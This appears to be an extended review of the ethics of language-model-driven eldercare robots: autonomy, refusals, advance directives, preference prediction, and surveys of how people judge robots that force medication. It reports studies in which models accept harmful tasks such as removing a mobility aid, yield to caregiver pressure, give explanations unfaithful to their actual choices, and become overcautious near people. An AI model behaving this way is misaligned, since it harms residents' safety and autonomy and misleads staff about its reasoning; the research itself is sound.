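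The list of tools limits the robot more firmly than the prompt does. A robot with no tool for putting a pill in someone's mouth cannot do it, whatever text the model produces. The prompt only makes some responses more likely than others, so a system like GRACE adds a separate guard.

Speech recognition, the first step, can also introduce mistakes. If the software turns "I've had it" into "I'll have it", the model will treat a refusal as agreement. Qiu and colleagues found that accents and noisy rooms cause problems for these robots. They describe the usual safeguards as modest, often only a prompt instruction not to give medical advice. Few studies report how staff should step in when the system is uncertain.

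Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's uses and limits, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example. Running a medication robot on this model would therefore go against Google DeepMind's conditions.

### Constitutions and tests of danger

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that designers put in a language model's prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write such rules from pictures of risky scenes and from hospital injury reports. To check an instruction, they give the model the constitution, the instruction, an image and a description of the situation, and ask whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot cook is about to leave the kitchen with the stove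 on. The model labels this a violation, cites the rule about fire hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first.

Sermanet and colleagues tested their constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The highest agreement was 84.3 percent. Automatically amending the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

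One ASIMOV question concerns a 68-year-old woman who wants something from the top shelf of her closet and is about to stand on the very edge of a chair. Most people would advise against it, but a robot would still have to decide what to do if she told it to leave her alone. Sermanet and colleagues accept that people differ about what is desirable, and they don't propose one constitution for everyone. A care home could add a rule such as "do not block a resident who understands the risk", but the model would then have to judge whether the resident understands it.

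Later tests are harder, but they also focus on danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on written scenarios based on real injuries. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. The top models scored lower, at 74 percent, when asked how a particular action would change the danger. So a robot that correctly predicts a fall may still misjudge whether stepping in would help.

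Models from late 2026 still cause harm when they control a robot. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on robot arms in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Harm rates, which included potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9 to 77 percent. Some models became overly cautious when people were near the physical robot, although they had handled similar scenes smoothly in simulation.

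These researchers use "refusal" to mean the robot's refusal to carry out a harmful instruction. Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, also measures whether a model asks for human help when it is uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). This would be useful when a robot cannot tell whether a person's refusal is considered or confused, but Parada does not mention people who refuse help.

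An older test shows that a model can overlook harm to someone's freedom. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports whether four models of the time would accept various harmful tasks. The only task all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission, by moving it into a corner. Each prompt ran only once, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Still, a care robot could easily do the same while tidying up, or to stop an unsteady resident from walking. She would then be unable to leave the room without help.

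### The cost of protecting older users

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRANDGUARD* that chatbots do too little to protect older people. Their example is a request for instructions on repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is riskier for someone with limited mobility. They collected 10,404 prompts and responses covering 50 such risks. They count a response as safe only if it points out the age-related danger and avoids enabling it, for instance by suggesting that the person wait for help.

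Fan and colleagues tested language models on 500 risky requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded safely to 89.8 percent of them, GPT-5.1 to 56.2 percent and GPT-4.1-mini to 22.6 percent. All three have newer successors. When asked directly whether the requests were unsafe, most models flagged at least 60 percent of them. For some models, the share flagged was up to 50 percentage points higher than the share answered safely.

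These scores reward caution toward anyone who is identifiably old. A model that warns a retired electrician about the fall and then explains the repair fails the second criterion, even if he has understood the warning. Fan and colleagues say that their two criteria avoid unnecessary refusals, and they include safe requests that can reveal false alarms. But they made those requests by removing the danger from the risky ones, so the requests can't be used to measure how often a model overprotects someone who knows about a danger and accepts it, as many residents who refuse help do.

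One of their safeguards lets caregivers write their own safety rules. That could help a daughter whose mother keeps falling for scams, but it would also let an anxious son write rules his mother would reject, without consulting her.

### Inferring a model's priorities from its choices

Tests of medical decisions come closer to the conflict over the tablet. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) developed VALUEPRISM, a method for measuring how much weight a doctor or model gives to autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home.

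They scored each recommendation +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. From these they calculate duty differentials, as the Andersons do. A statistical model then finds the weights (w) that best explain the choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w_A ΔA + w_B ΔB + w_N ΔN + w_J ΔJ

In an invented example, accepting a refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while pressing the patient does the reverse. The differentials for accepting are 2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. With weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.6 for beneficence, the log-odds are 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, so this decision-maker would accept about 60 percent of the time. The researchers convert the weights into shares that total 100 percent, so someone who cared equally about all four values would have a 25 percent share for each.

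Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered every case once. The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7 percent. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave it only 6 to 13 percent. The other eight were no further from the group's overall priorities than most individual physicians were. If a care home chose one of the four models for its robot, the robot would be much more likely to put other values ahead of a patient's wishes, even though no one had decided that it should.

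The exact shares are less certain than this comparison. When other physicians rescored the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although the order of the models by distance from the physicians changed little. A share also averages over very different cases. If a doctor always accepted a competent patient's refusal but gave autonomy little weight in an epidemic, the doctor's share for autonomy would fall somewhere in between.

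By contrast, *PrinciplismQA* (2025), another benchmark, reports that most models did best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence, often putting a patient's autonomy or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. It grades how well models answer ethics questions, while VALUEPRISM infers priorities from forced choices, so both results could be right. Together, they do not support a general claim that language models lean toward autonomy or benefit.

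*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) includes a few cases that are even closer to a resident's refusal. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attack has chest pain. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and he refuses all help from the ambulance crew. The question is whether the crew should take him to the hospital. Seven of the 44 yes-or-no cases concerned refusals of treatment.

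The models, all now old, often disagreed with the majority of a panel of five physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the majority in 27 cases and Llama 3.1 in 26. Gemini 1.5 agreed in 22, the number expected from flipping a coin. Mugu and colleagues don't report whether the models overrode patients too often or accepted what they said too often.

After the researchers revised the prompts, the models matched the panel in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. But the researchers used these same cases to revise the prompts until they could find no further improvement, so the gain might not carry over to new ones. One revision also gave the models a strong hint. The original question was whether a surgeon could operate on an injured girl whose teacher had brought her in, and the revised question was whether the surgeon had the necessary consent. A model would get no such hint about the ethical issue when a resident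 pushes a tablet away.

### Stable answers and uneven cultures

In VALUEPRISM, 11 of the 12 models typically gave the same recommendation all ten times they were given a case, including in cases that divided the physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70 percent of the physicians' votes.

Chandak and colleagues reworded the morally important sentences in each case and tried them on three models. Rewording changed fewer than 9 percent of the recommendations, compared with 3 percent when they repeated the original. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23 percent. The models were therefore responding to the content and not just the phrasing, but most recommendations stayed the same even when the values in the case were reversed.

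A language model's consistency is welcome when a resident asks the same question twice, but it also means that every resident in a home gets the same priorities, rather than the different points of view they would get from several nurses. Misselhorn raised this problem about rules from experts, though in this case no expert chose these priorities.

The priorities may also fit some cultures better than others. Ng, who proposed the approved menu of robot modes, tested this with Kasneci in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). They asked four models whom a robot should help first. In one care scenario, a child and a grandparent both need a companion robot's comfort, and whoever has to wait may be distressed all night. The audit covered nine scenarios, four countries with their languages, and four prompt styles. With 100 repetitions of each combination,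 it produced 57,600 decisions.

Ng and Kasneci tested whether language models reproduced the differences between countries found in the Moral Machine Experiment, an online study in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. One such difference is how strongly people favor the young over the old. By their measure, the models did nearly twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. Telling a model to reason first could make its answers worse, and only examples that contrasted different cultures helped with any consistency.

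The audit shows that a designer can't assume a sentence about local values in the prompt will have the intended effect. However, it doesn't cover refusals, and choices about car crashes are a doubtful guide to decisions about care. The models tested also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which are out of date.

### When the stated reasons don't settle the choice

When the Andersons' robot explains an action, it cites the clause that determined that action. A language model can give a good explanation based on reasons that had much less influence on its choice.

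In VALUEPRISM, the models' explanations mentioned an average of 86 percent of the values at stake, with both sides of each dilemma counted equally. If asked ten times, a model would usually have made the same recommendation every time, even though a physician reading one of its explanations might think the decision had been a difficult one.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two patient cases and added statements of the patient's values, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models reported taking these values into account every time, but their ratings of how aggressive the treatment should be moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Statements about autonomy had the smallest effect, about a third of a point. Requiring GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning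 did not increase the effect.

This was a small pilot, and the models rated their own recommendations. A small change is not always a mistake, since a patient who wants to make her own decisions may still want aggressive treatment. But the results are a reason not to judge a robot by its explanations alone. A language model can easily generate the sentence "I understand that this is your choice", and a resident who hears it may stop objecting just before the robot messages the nurse.

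### Giving way to whoever is talking

A language model can also be too easy to persuade. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested models as medical advisers to people caring for an older parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations, the caregiver kept asking for an option that was worse for the patient according to clinical guidance. The table shows how often advice that was appropriate at first became inappropriate within five turns.

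| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver prefers the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |

Another language model judged the responses, and its ratings may overstate the effect of pressure. On a sample of the conversations, pressure raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points according to the model's ratings, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to those of two medical trainees.

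In 112 eldercare cases, the researchers then had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse option. Pressure from the patient raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points, and pressure from the child raised it by 33.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

If an older woman insists on a treatment that is worse for her health, a model that gives way may be respecting her autonomy, but it is not doing so if it gives way to her son. The benchmark counts both as failures despite this moral difference. A model that yields about equally to patient and son is deferring to whoever is talking to it, which can look like respect for autonomy when that person is the patient. In a care home, a robot using such a model might accept a resident's refusal to take a tablet, then start pressing her to take it after her son argues with the robot.

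When a caregiver was pushing for the worse option, the models seldom asked about the patient's own preferences or suggested checking them. They did so in 12.6 percent of the responses where the advice first went wrong, and in 17.5 percent of the final responses of conversations where the advice held up. In the cases about children, adding an instruction to put the patient's care first reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7 to 42.1 percent, which is still a serious problem.

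A model's judgment may also depend on who is named as the decision-maker. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. The models favored justice, mostly in the sense of equal shares, when a committee decided. They moved toward beneficence when clinicians decided and toward autonomy when patients did. The committee cases may have differed in other ways too, but a designer who writes "the care team makes the final decision" in a robot's prompt should check whether those words change how the robot treats a refusal.

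### Asking why

A language model's greatest advantage is that it can ask the resident why she refused and use her answer. If she says the pill makes her dizzy, the nurse gets a message about a side effect instead of a missed dose. Predicting her wishes from old records would be a poor substitute for asking her while she can still answer for herself.

Models don't reliably use this ability. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) examines conversations about health between people and language models. The models typically left users free to decide but rarely asked questions to involve them. In one exception, the model asked relevant questions and suggested working with the user to find the cause of their pain. In a worse conversation, a model listed alarming diagnoses without finding out more about the person.

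These robots respond to a refusal with silence or pressure, but people in eldercare want something in between. According to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), everyone interviewed, including relatives and care staff, thought a resident's autonomy should come before care when she refuses a therapy session. Every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". A language model is much better suited to motivating a resident than a robot that can only repeat a reminder, but it would have to recognize when encouragement has become pressure.

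No known trial has tested a robot run by a language model with a resident who was refusing care. The trials that Qiu and colleagues review mostly measure whether people find the robots usable and engaging. The clinical dilemmas test the conflict between autonomy and benefit, but they give the model the patient's wishes in writing. Chandak and colleagues also designed their dilemmas to rule out an obvious third option and make delay difficult, so that the choices would be comparable. In the tablet case, though, the best response may be to ask what is wrong and come back after the daughter's visit.

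## Earlier wishes: advance decisions, value profiles and the moral avatar

When a resident can't explain why she refused help, her caregivers may have to rely on what she wanted before.

Ruth, an invented example, ran a hotel for 30 years. Soon after a diagnosis of dementia, while she could still decide for herself, she wrote, "When I can't manage on my own, I want to be kept clean and to have my medicine." Eight years later she lives in a care home with a robot that can offer tablets, wash her face and arms, and call staff. When it comes near her with a washcloth or a tablet, she pushes it away and can't say why.

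Both the letter and the push are Ruth's, so respect for autonomy seems to support following either one. The usual legal approach puts the letter first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* entry, a person deciding for a patient should follow the patient's written instructions if they exist, otherwise work out what the patient would have chosen, and consider the patient's general best interests only if neither is possible. The entry points out that this order suits patients who have lost consciousness and so have no new interests, but Ruth is awake and may have new interests. Her letter is also harder to follow than a written refusal of treatment, because others can honor a refusal by leaving the patient alone, while someone has to touch Ruth to keep her clean.

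### Dworkin: the earlier decision still governs

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following the letter. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we respect choices that seem bad for the person who makes them because autonomy protects each person's ability to shape a whole life around their own values. The idea that people usually know their own interests best doesn't explain why we let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't, or let a patient give up treatment so that somebody else can have it. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape her life, so in his view she no longer has a right to decide against her own interests. Her earlier decisions keep their authority, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

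He defends this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one:

1. He needs blood and, with a clear mind, begs for it. Doctors should give it to him.
2. There are two possible reasons. Either the document was only ever evidence of what he wants now, or his plea is a new autonomous decision that cancels it.
3. Suppose instead that an accident has left him deranged when he begs, and that he will recover and be appalled if he has had the blood. If the document is only evidence, doctors should still give it to him. Dworkin thinks that this would violate his autonomy, so the document must be more than evidence.
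4. Someone might object that only his later regret matters here. But if he begged with a clear mind and was sure to regret it tomorrow, doctors should still agree. Dworkin infers that the difference lies in his capacity when he begs.

On this view, a decision stands unless the person changes their mind while still competent. Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences", because it can mean denying life-prolonging care to someone who pleads for it. He allows that there may be good reasons to give the care anyway, but doing so would go against the person's autonomy.

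The last step shows only that future regret is not enough to defeat a competent plea. Regret could still be part of what makes the deranged plea different. Ruth will not recover, so she will never regret that somebody left her unwashed.

A robot built on Dworkin's view would treat Ruth's push as resistance to her own earlier decision, not as a refusal that overrides it. But the robot still wouldn't be entitled to hold her wrist, because precedent autonomy requires "an actual past decision contemplating the circumstances", and Ruth may never have imagined fighting off a machine. Dworkin also notes that opposing people with dementia can agitate them so much that it does more harm than good. The robot should therefore stop and bring in staff, who would start by assuming that Ruth has asked for this care.

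### Dresser: the interests she has now

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, thinks caregivers should act on the patient's present interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out two of her arguments from 1986. The first is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in serving interests that the patient no longer has. The second is that if dementia destroys enough of a person's memory and personality, the patient may not be the same person who wrote the instructions, and one person has no right to run another's life. Dworkin believes that identity survives dementia, but he concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't.

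Dworkin's reply to the first argument relies on a distinction from his later work between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and they end when the person can no longer have those feelings. Critical interests concern whether what a person values comes about, whether or not the person experiences it. If a sailor cared about preserving his boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Ruth's wish to be clean could be a critical interest, particularly if she spent her working life keeping herself and her hotel presentable.

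In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that caregivers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her reasoning extends to washing and tablets. The robot would assess how each one helps Ruth today. Washing sore skin might be worth a minute's annoyance, but washing her hair before visitors come probably wouldn't be. The case for giving her a painkiller would be stronger than the case for a tablet she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit from.

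*Remaining True to Ourselves*, a philosophy article, quotes a blunter version of the present-interests view, which calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity, privacy and bodily integrity affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. If that were true of Ruth, her dignity would be no reason to wash her, and handling her against her will wouldn't wrong her by violating her bodily integrity. Only her fear and discomfort would count against it, so a gentle enough robot could do almost anything to her.

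### Jaworska: the values that survive

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with much of Dworkin's framework, but her paper *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) disputes his claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Someone with Alzheimer's disease can lose the second ability while keeping the first. A woman in the middle stages may still care about her family or about helping others, yet be too confused to work out what to do about it. For Jaworska, the woman's ability to value gives her present interests authority, and whoever decides for her should help her act on them.

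This makes the push harder to interpret but gives caregivers signs to look for. If Ruth still frowns at a stain on her blouse or pats her hair when her son arrives, she probably still values being presentable and may be pushing away cold water or a strange machine. The robot should then help her get clean in a way she accepts, perhaps by handing her a warm cloth to wipe her own face. If she shows no sign of caring how she looks but brightens when her son sits with her, his company matters more than her old standards, and nobody should spoil his visit with a struggle over a wash.

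Some philosophers require even less for autonomy. The same entry describes Seana Shiffrin's view that a central point of autonomy is to let people control their experiences through their own choices, which they can do without any lasting values. *Advance decisions in dementia*, a 2019 article in a medical ethics journal, similarly argues that people with dementia have some right to autonomy in the present because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them. Deciding who touches her may be one of the last choices Ruth can make. A robot following Shiffrin's view would stop each time Ruth pushed it away, whether or not the push reflected her values. Defenders of Dworkin can answer that choices expressing a person's values matter far more than passing preferences. That answer is persuasive when a lifelong conviction conflicts with a whim, but less so when the "preference" is fear of being held.

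### A care system that learns its user's values

Ruth makes two requests in her letter and leaves almost everything else open. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, has proposed a care system that would have much more information about its user. She developed the idea from her objection that the Andersons' rule, which comes from ethicists, is the same for every resident. The Andersons have since tried to include public opinion, but Misselhorn says in *Machine Ethics in Care* that this would only add the majority's view to the experts'.

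She also finds the three duties too coarse. They don't separate physical health from mental well-being, and they may not cover dignity, privacy or self-esteem. Washing Ruth protects her skin, may preserve her dignity and may frighten her, and a single harm score would merge all three effects.

Misselhorn set out the steps for building an alternative in 2019:

1. Interview older people about what matters to them in care. The list of values draws on the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which identifies what people need to be able to do and be in order to live well. Ethicists then discuss the list with them in focus groups, partly to catch distorted preferences, such as those of a person who feels too useless to deserve care.
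2. Write scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, how soon and how insistently should the system intervene when someone hasn't moved for a while?
3. Turn the scenarios into a form that software can process.
4. Have each user choose between options in the scenarios. The system infers how the user ranks the values, applies the ranking to new situations, and keeps adjusting it as the user judges its decisions.

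The design also includes regular checks that the system works properly, and the system would switch itself off if it became unsafe. In her 2024 article, Misselhorn adds that users must be able to override its decisions at any time. She calls the result a moral avatar, a "representation or extension of the user's moral character". She suggests it might protect a user's autonomy better than relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own views. She responds to the worry that users would be handing their moral decisions to a machine by saying that the avatar decides only where they can't, and that training it exercises their moral judgment.

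Nobody had built such a system in 2019, and the 2024 article still describes only a design. Misselhorn also intends it only for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. Ruth might have qualified at the start of her illness but wouldn't now.

That restriction avoids a problem that any long-term user could face. Suppose Ruth had trained an avatar when she wrote her letter. If it kept learning from her reactions, each push would count as a correction, and within weeks her profile might indicate that she had never cared much about being clean. If its designers froze her profile when she lost capacity, it would keep her old values, but she could no longer override a machine meant to be an extension of herself. The designers would in effect have to choose between Dresser and Dworkin, and set the date from which that choice applied.

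On Dworkin's view, a profile also has less authority than a letter. If the software infers from 20 scenarios that Ruth ranks cleanliness above comfort, that is good evidence of her values, but she has not decided that anyone should wash her while she resists.

### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Because most people leave no such profile and many leave no letter, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. It would draw on a large survey of the treatment people would want, and use a patient's age, sex and other characteristics to estimate what that patient would have chosen. Critics objected that a guess based on similar people does not respect the individual.

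A group including Rid and Wendler has since proposed a personalized version, built by fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The texts would come from or describe the patient, and could include e-mails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They want doctors and relatives to consider the prediction alongside other information rather than treat it as the decision.

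The case for a predictor rests on how often relatives get it wrong. They misjudge a patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to research that Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, cite. So far, software does about as well:

- Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built a similar predictor using different machine-learning methods. Earp and colleagues report that its average accuracy reached 70.6 percent.
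- Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports 70.5 percent for GPT-4, an older model, which inferred people's preferences from a small sample of their answers. In another of the experiments, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten and then leveled off.
- Sim and colleagues had 15 people train a GPT-4o program to decide about resuscitation on their behalf. Participants agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time across five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life.

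The last figure, though the most impressive, is the least relevant to Ruth because the participants were 53 years old on average and entered their preferences at the start of each round. The program did not have to reconstruct those preferences from old messages. None of these figures comes from patients who had lost capacity. As Earp and colleagues acknowledge, such patients can't confirm the prediction, and if they recover, they may not answer as they would have before.

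Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor has no good use. If a patient's records show what she wanted, reading them is better than using a predictor. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's text, but the answer may still sound like her. Fine-tuning also discards the date and setting of a remark, so the model can't distinguish a joke from a considered statement. Marchegiani proposes software that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date, source and context, so that relatives and doctors can interpret them.

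The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since a hundred remarks might reveal a pattern that no single one does. But Marchegiani's retriever suits Ruth's case better than a predictor. The staff already know that she wanted to be clean, but not whether she would still have wanted that if it meant a struggle. If the software found an old email about her mother's nursing home that said: "Two of them held Mum down to wash her. Never again," it could help a nurse more than a 70 percent prediction.

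Better predictions would not remove every objection. In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) criticizes the argument that predicting preferences more accurately means respecting autonomy better. Dworkin would agree that prediction is not enough, because he thinks autonomy lets people construct their own lives rather than have others construct consistent ones for them. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the opposite worry, that a very accurate predictor might oblige relatives and doctors to follow it even when they think something else would be better for the patient now. If a robot confidently predicted that Ruth would have wanted her wash, a nurse could find it harder to postpone it.

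Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that avoids much of this. A predictor could draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. Ruth could have answered the question "Should we wash you even if you push us away?" herself, and her answer would have been an actual decision about the situation she is in now.

### Three ways to encode the letter

The simplest way for a designer to make the robot take account of the letter is to add it to a score, as the Andersons' systems might. Suppose washing Ruth gets +2 on autonomy because of her letter and −2 because she is pushing the robot away. The total is 0, the same as for a resident who has never cared either way. The program no longer records the conflict, and a small change in the harm score would decide whether the robot washes her. Scoring the letter and the push as two separate duties would keep the conflict visible, but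 the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give each, and Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about that.

A written rule with exceptions, like those for the dressing robot, is easier to dispute:

- When a wash is due, offer it.
- Unless she pushes the robot away, in which case stop and offer again later in a different way.
- Unless she has also gone two days without a wash or has sore skin, in which case stop, tell the nurse and show the nurse her letter.

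Here the letter affects how soon a human gets involved, but it never permits the robot to continue while she resists. Tablets would need their own rule, with a much shorter delay for any drug she can't safely miss. The weakness is that somebody has to decide what "clean" means, and two days might have horrified Ruth.

The letter can also serve as evidence of what she values now, which fits Jaworska's view best. As an invented example, suppose the letter makes it 80 percent likely that Ruth still cares about being clean. Suppose also that residents who care push the washcloth away half the time, because of cold or pain, while those who don't care push it away 90 percent of the time. After one push, the probability that she still cares is:

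(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 69 percent

After a second push it is about 55 percent, and after a third about 41 percent, so the letter counts for a lot at first and for less as the refusals accumulate. But the calculation treats each push as separate evidence. If the water was cold all three times, the second and third pushes add little information, and the figure should be well above 41 percent. The robot would learn more if it changed the water, the time of day or the person helping.

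Even a reliable estimate of 41 percent doesn't settle what the robot should do. The rule is a better guide to what it may do, and the evidence is more useful to the staff who have to work out what Ruth wants.

### Who may change the letter, and what a push can cancel

While Ruth was competent, she could change her letter whenever she liked. But Sim and colleagues point out that people rarely revisit such documents after completing them, and many don't know they can change them. A robot could help by bringing the letter up once a year.

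After she loses capacity, her son can tell staff what he remembers, but neither he nor the home that chooses the robot's settings should be able to rewrite her instructions. Otherwise the letter would gradually become a record of what suited them. It is safest to keep her words unchanged and store later observations separately, with names and dates. Even then, the letter may not be decisive. In Singapore, where Sim and colleagues work, advance care plans are not legally binding, and doctors must consider the patient's best interests.

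Whether Ruth can still revoke the letter depends on which account the designers accept. On Dworkin's account, she can't revoke it with a push. Even a clear "no more tablets" on a good morning might not count, because he thinks the capacity for autonomy has to extend over time, and a patient whose wishes contradict each other from one lucid spell to the next doesn't have it. On Dresser's account, the letter has no authority over Ruth's present interests, so there is little to revoke. On Jaworska's, the letter loses its authority once Ruth has stopped valuing what it was meant to protect, and one push is poor evidence of that.

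The robot can stop without settling this. If Ruth pushes it away, it can end today's wash and leave the letter in force for tomorrow. Dworkin could fairly object that canceling a hundred washes amounts to canceling the letter, so after a few refusals a nurse and Ruth's son should review what she seems to want and whether someone she trusts could help her instead. They may have days to do this if she refuses a blood pressure tablet, but perhaps only an hour if she refuses insulin, so in that case the robot should call the nurse at the first push. It still shouldn't try to give the injection itself, because pushing is the only way Ruth can still tell anyone that something is wrong.

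## How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

The case against letting a robot force medicine on Ruth rests mostly on philosophical argument. Psychologists have also asked the public what they think of a robot that uses force, and whether they would judge a human nurse differently. The answers matter to designers because a care home is unlikely to keep a robot whose behavior appalls residents and their families. Some researchers also want to use public opinion to write the robot's rules.

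### Thirty residents hear about a robot nurse

For *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first studied people who might one day depend on such a robot. An anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, with an average age of 80, from nine residential homes in southern Finland. Each resident heard a short story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force.

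Most participants reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many thought about this so intensely that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily activities felt most threatened. A few who needed the most care reacted less strongly and "supposed they would get used to anything". The people a robot would most often handle may have stopped expecting much control, which is a reason not to treat their lack of protest as approval.

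The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a nurse would be worse, because a person would knowingly violate the patient's autonomy. Many others said they could at least ask a nurse for reasons, and the nurse could check with the doctor. Two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication. Many weren't sure who was ultimately responsible, but were adamant that it wasn't the robot.

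The residents heard only the version with force, so the interviews can't show how they would have judged a robot that left the patient alone. The team compared the two versions in experiments, but with other participants.

### Four experiments on forced medication

The experiments use a story set in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine, and the chief physician tells the nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it. Lena is a woman in some versions and a robot in others. Her experience, or the robot's database, indicates that the drug is not absolutely necessary. Lena then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the physician.

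Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about Lena's conduct, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The team averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval. Three of the experiments also varied another factor to test other explanations for the results.

| Participants | What else the story varied | Robot's score for using force, compared with the human nurse's |
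|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 lower |
| 981 people online | Lena is skilled, or keeps making mistakes | 0.58 lower if skilled, 0.68 lower if not |
| 268 library visitors | The patient is unchanged the next day, or dies | 0.56 lower if unchanged, 0.70 lower if dead |
| 500 people online | The order comes from a human doctor, or from an AI | Lower, with no clear difference between the two |

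(Laakasuo and colleagues give a total of 2,150 participants, but the samples they list add up to 2,103, including 219 whom they excluded from the second experiment.)

Participants consistently judged a robot more harshly than a human for using force. A robot that left the patient alone generally scored about as well as a human who did the same. The effects were modest. The choice between using force and leaving the patient alone explained 3 to 17 percent of the variation in scores, after allowing for the other factors. The extra penalty for a robot that used force explained 2 to 6 percent.

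The competence experiment tested whether people assume that robots are bad at nursing. Participants still marked the robot down for using force when the story praised its skill, so that assumption can't be the whole explanation. More surprisingly, they rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for forcing the patient than for disobeying the doctor. Another experiment, with 403 people recruited through student unions, found a similar reversal for a nurse whose colleagues disliked her. So people don't always rank a patient's refusal above a doctor's order, and they also seem to care whether the particular nurse is fit to defy a doctor.

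The outcome experiment tested for moral luck, the tendency to judge people by results they could not control. In half the stories, the patient died the next day from a sudden illness, and nothing connected the death to Lena's decision. Participants still gave lower scores overall when the patient died. A robot trained on approval ratings collected after the event could therefore learn to avoid decisions that had merely been unlucky.

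In the final experiment, participants did not judge forced medication more harshly when an AI was in charge. They approved of disobedience most when a robot defied an AI doctor.

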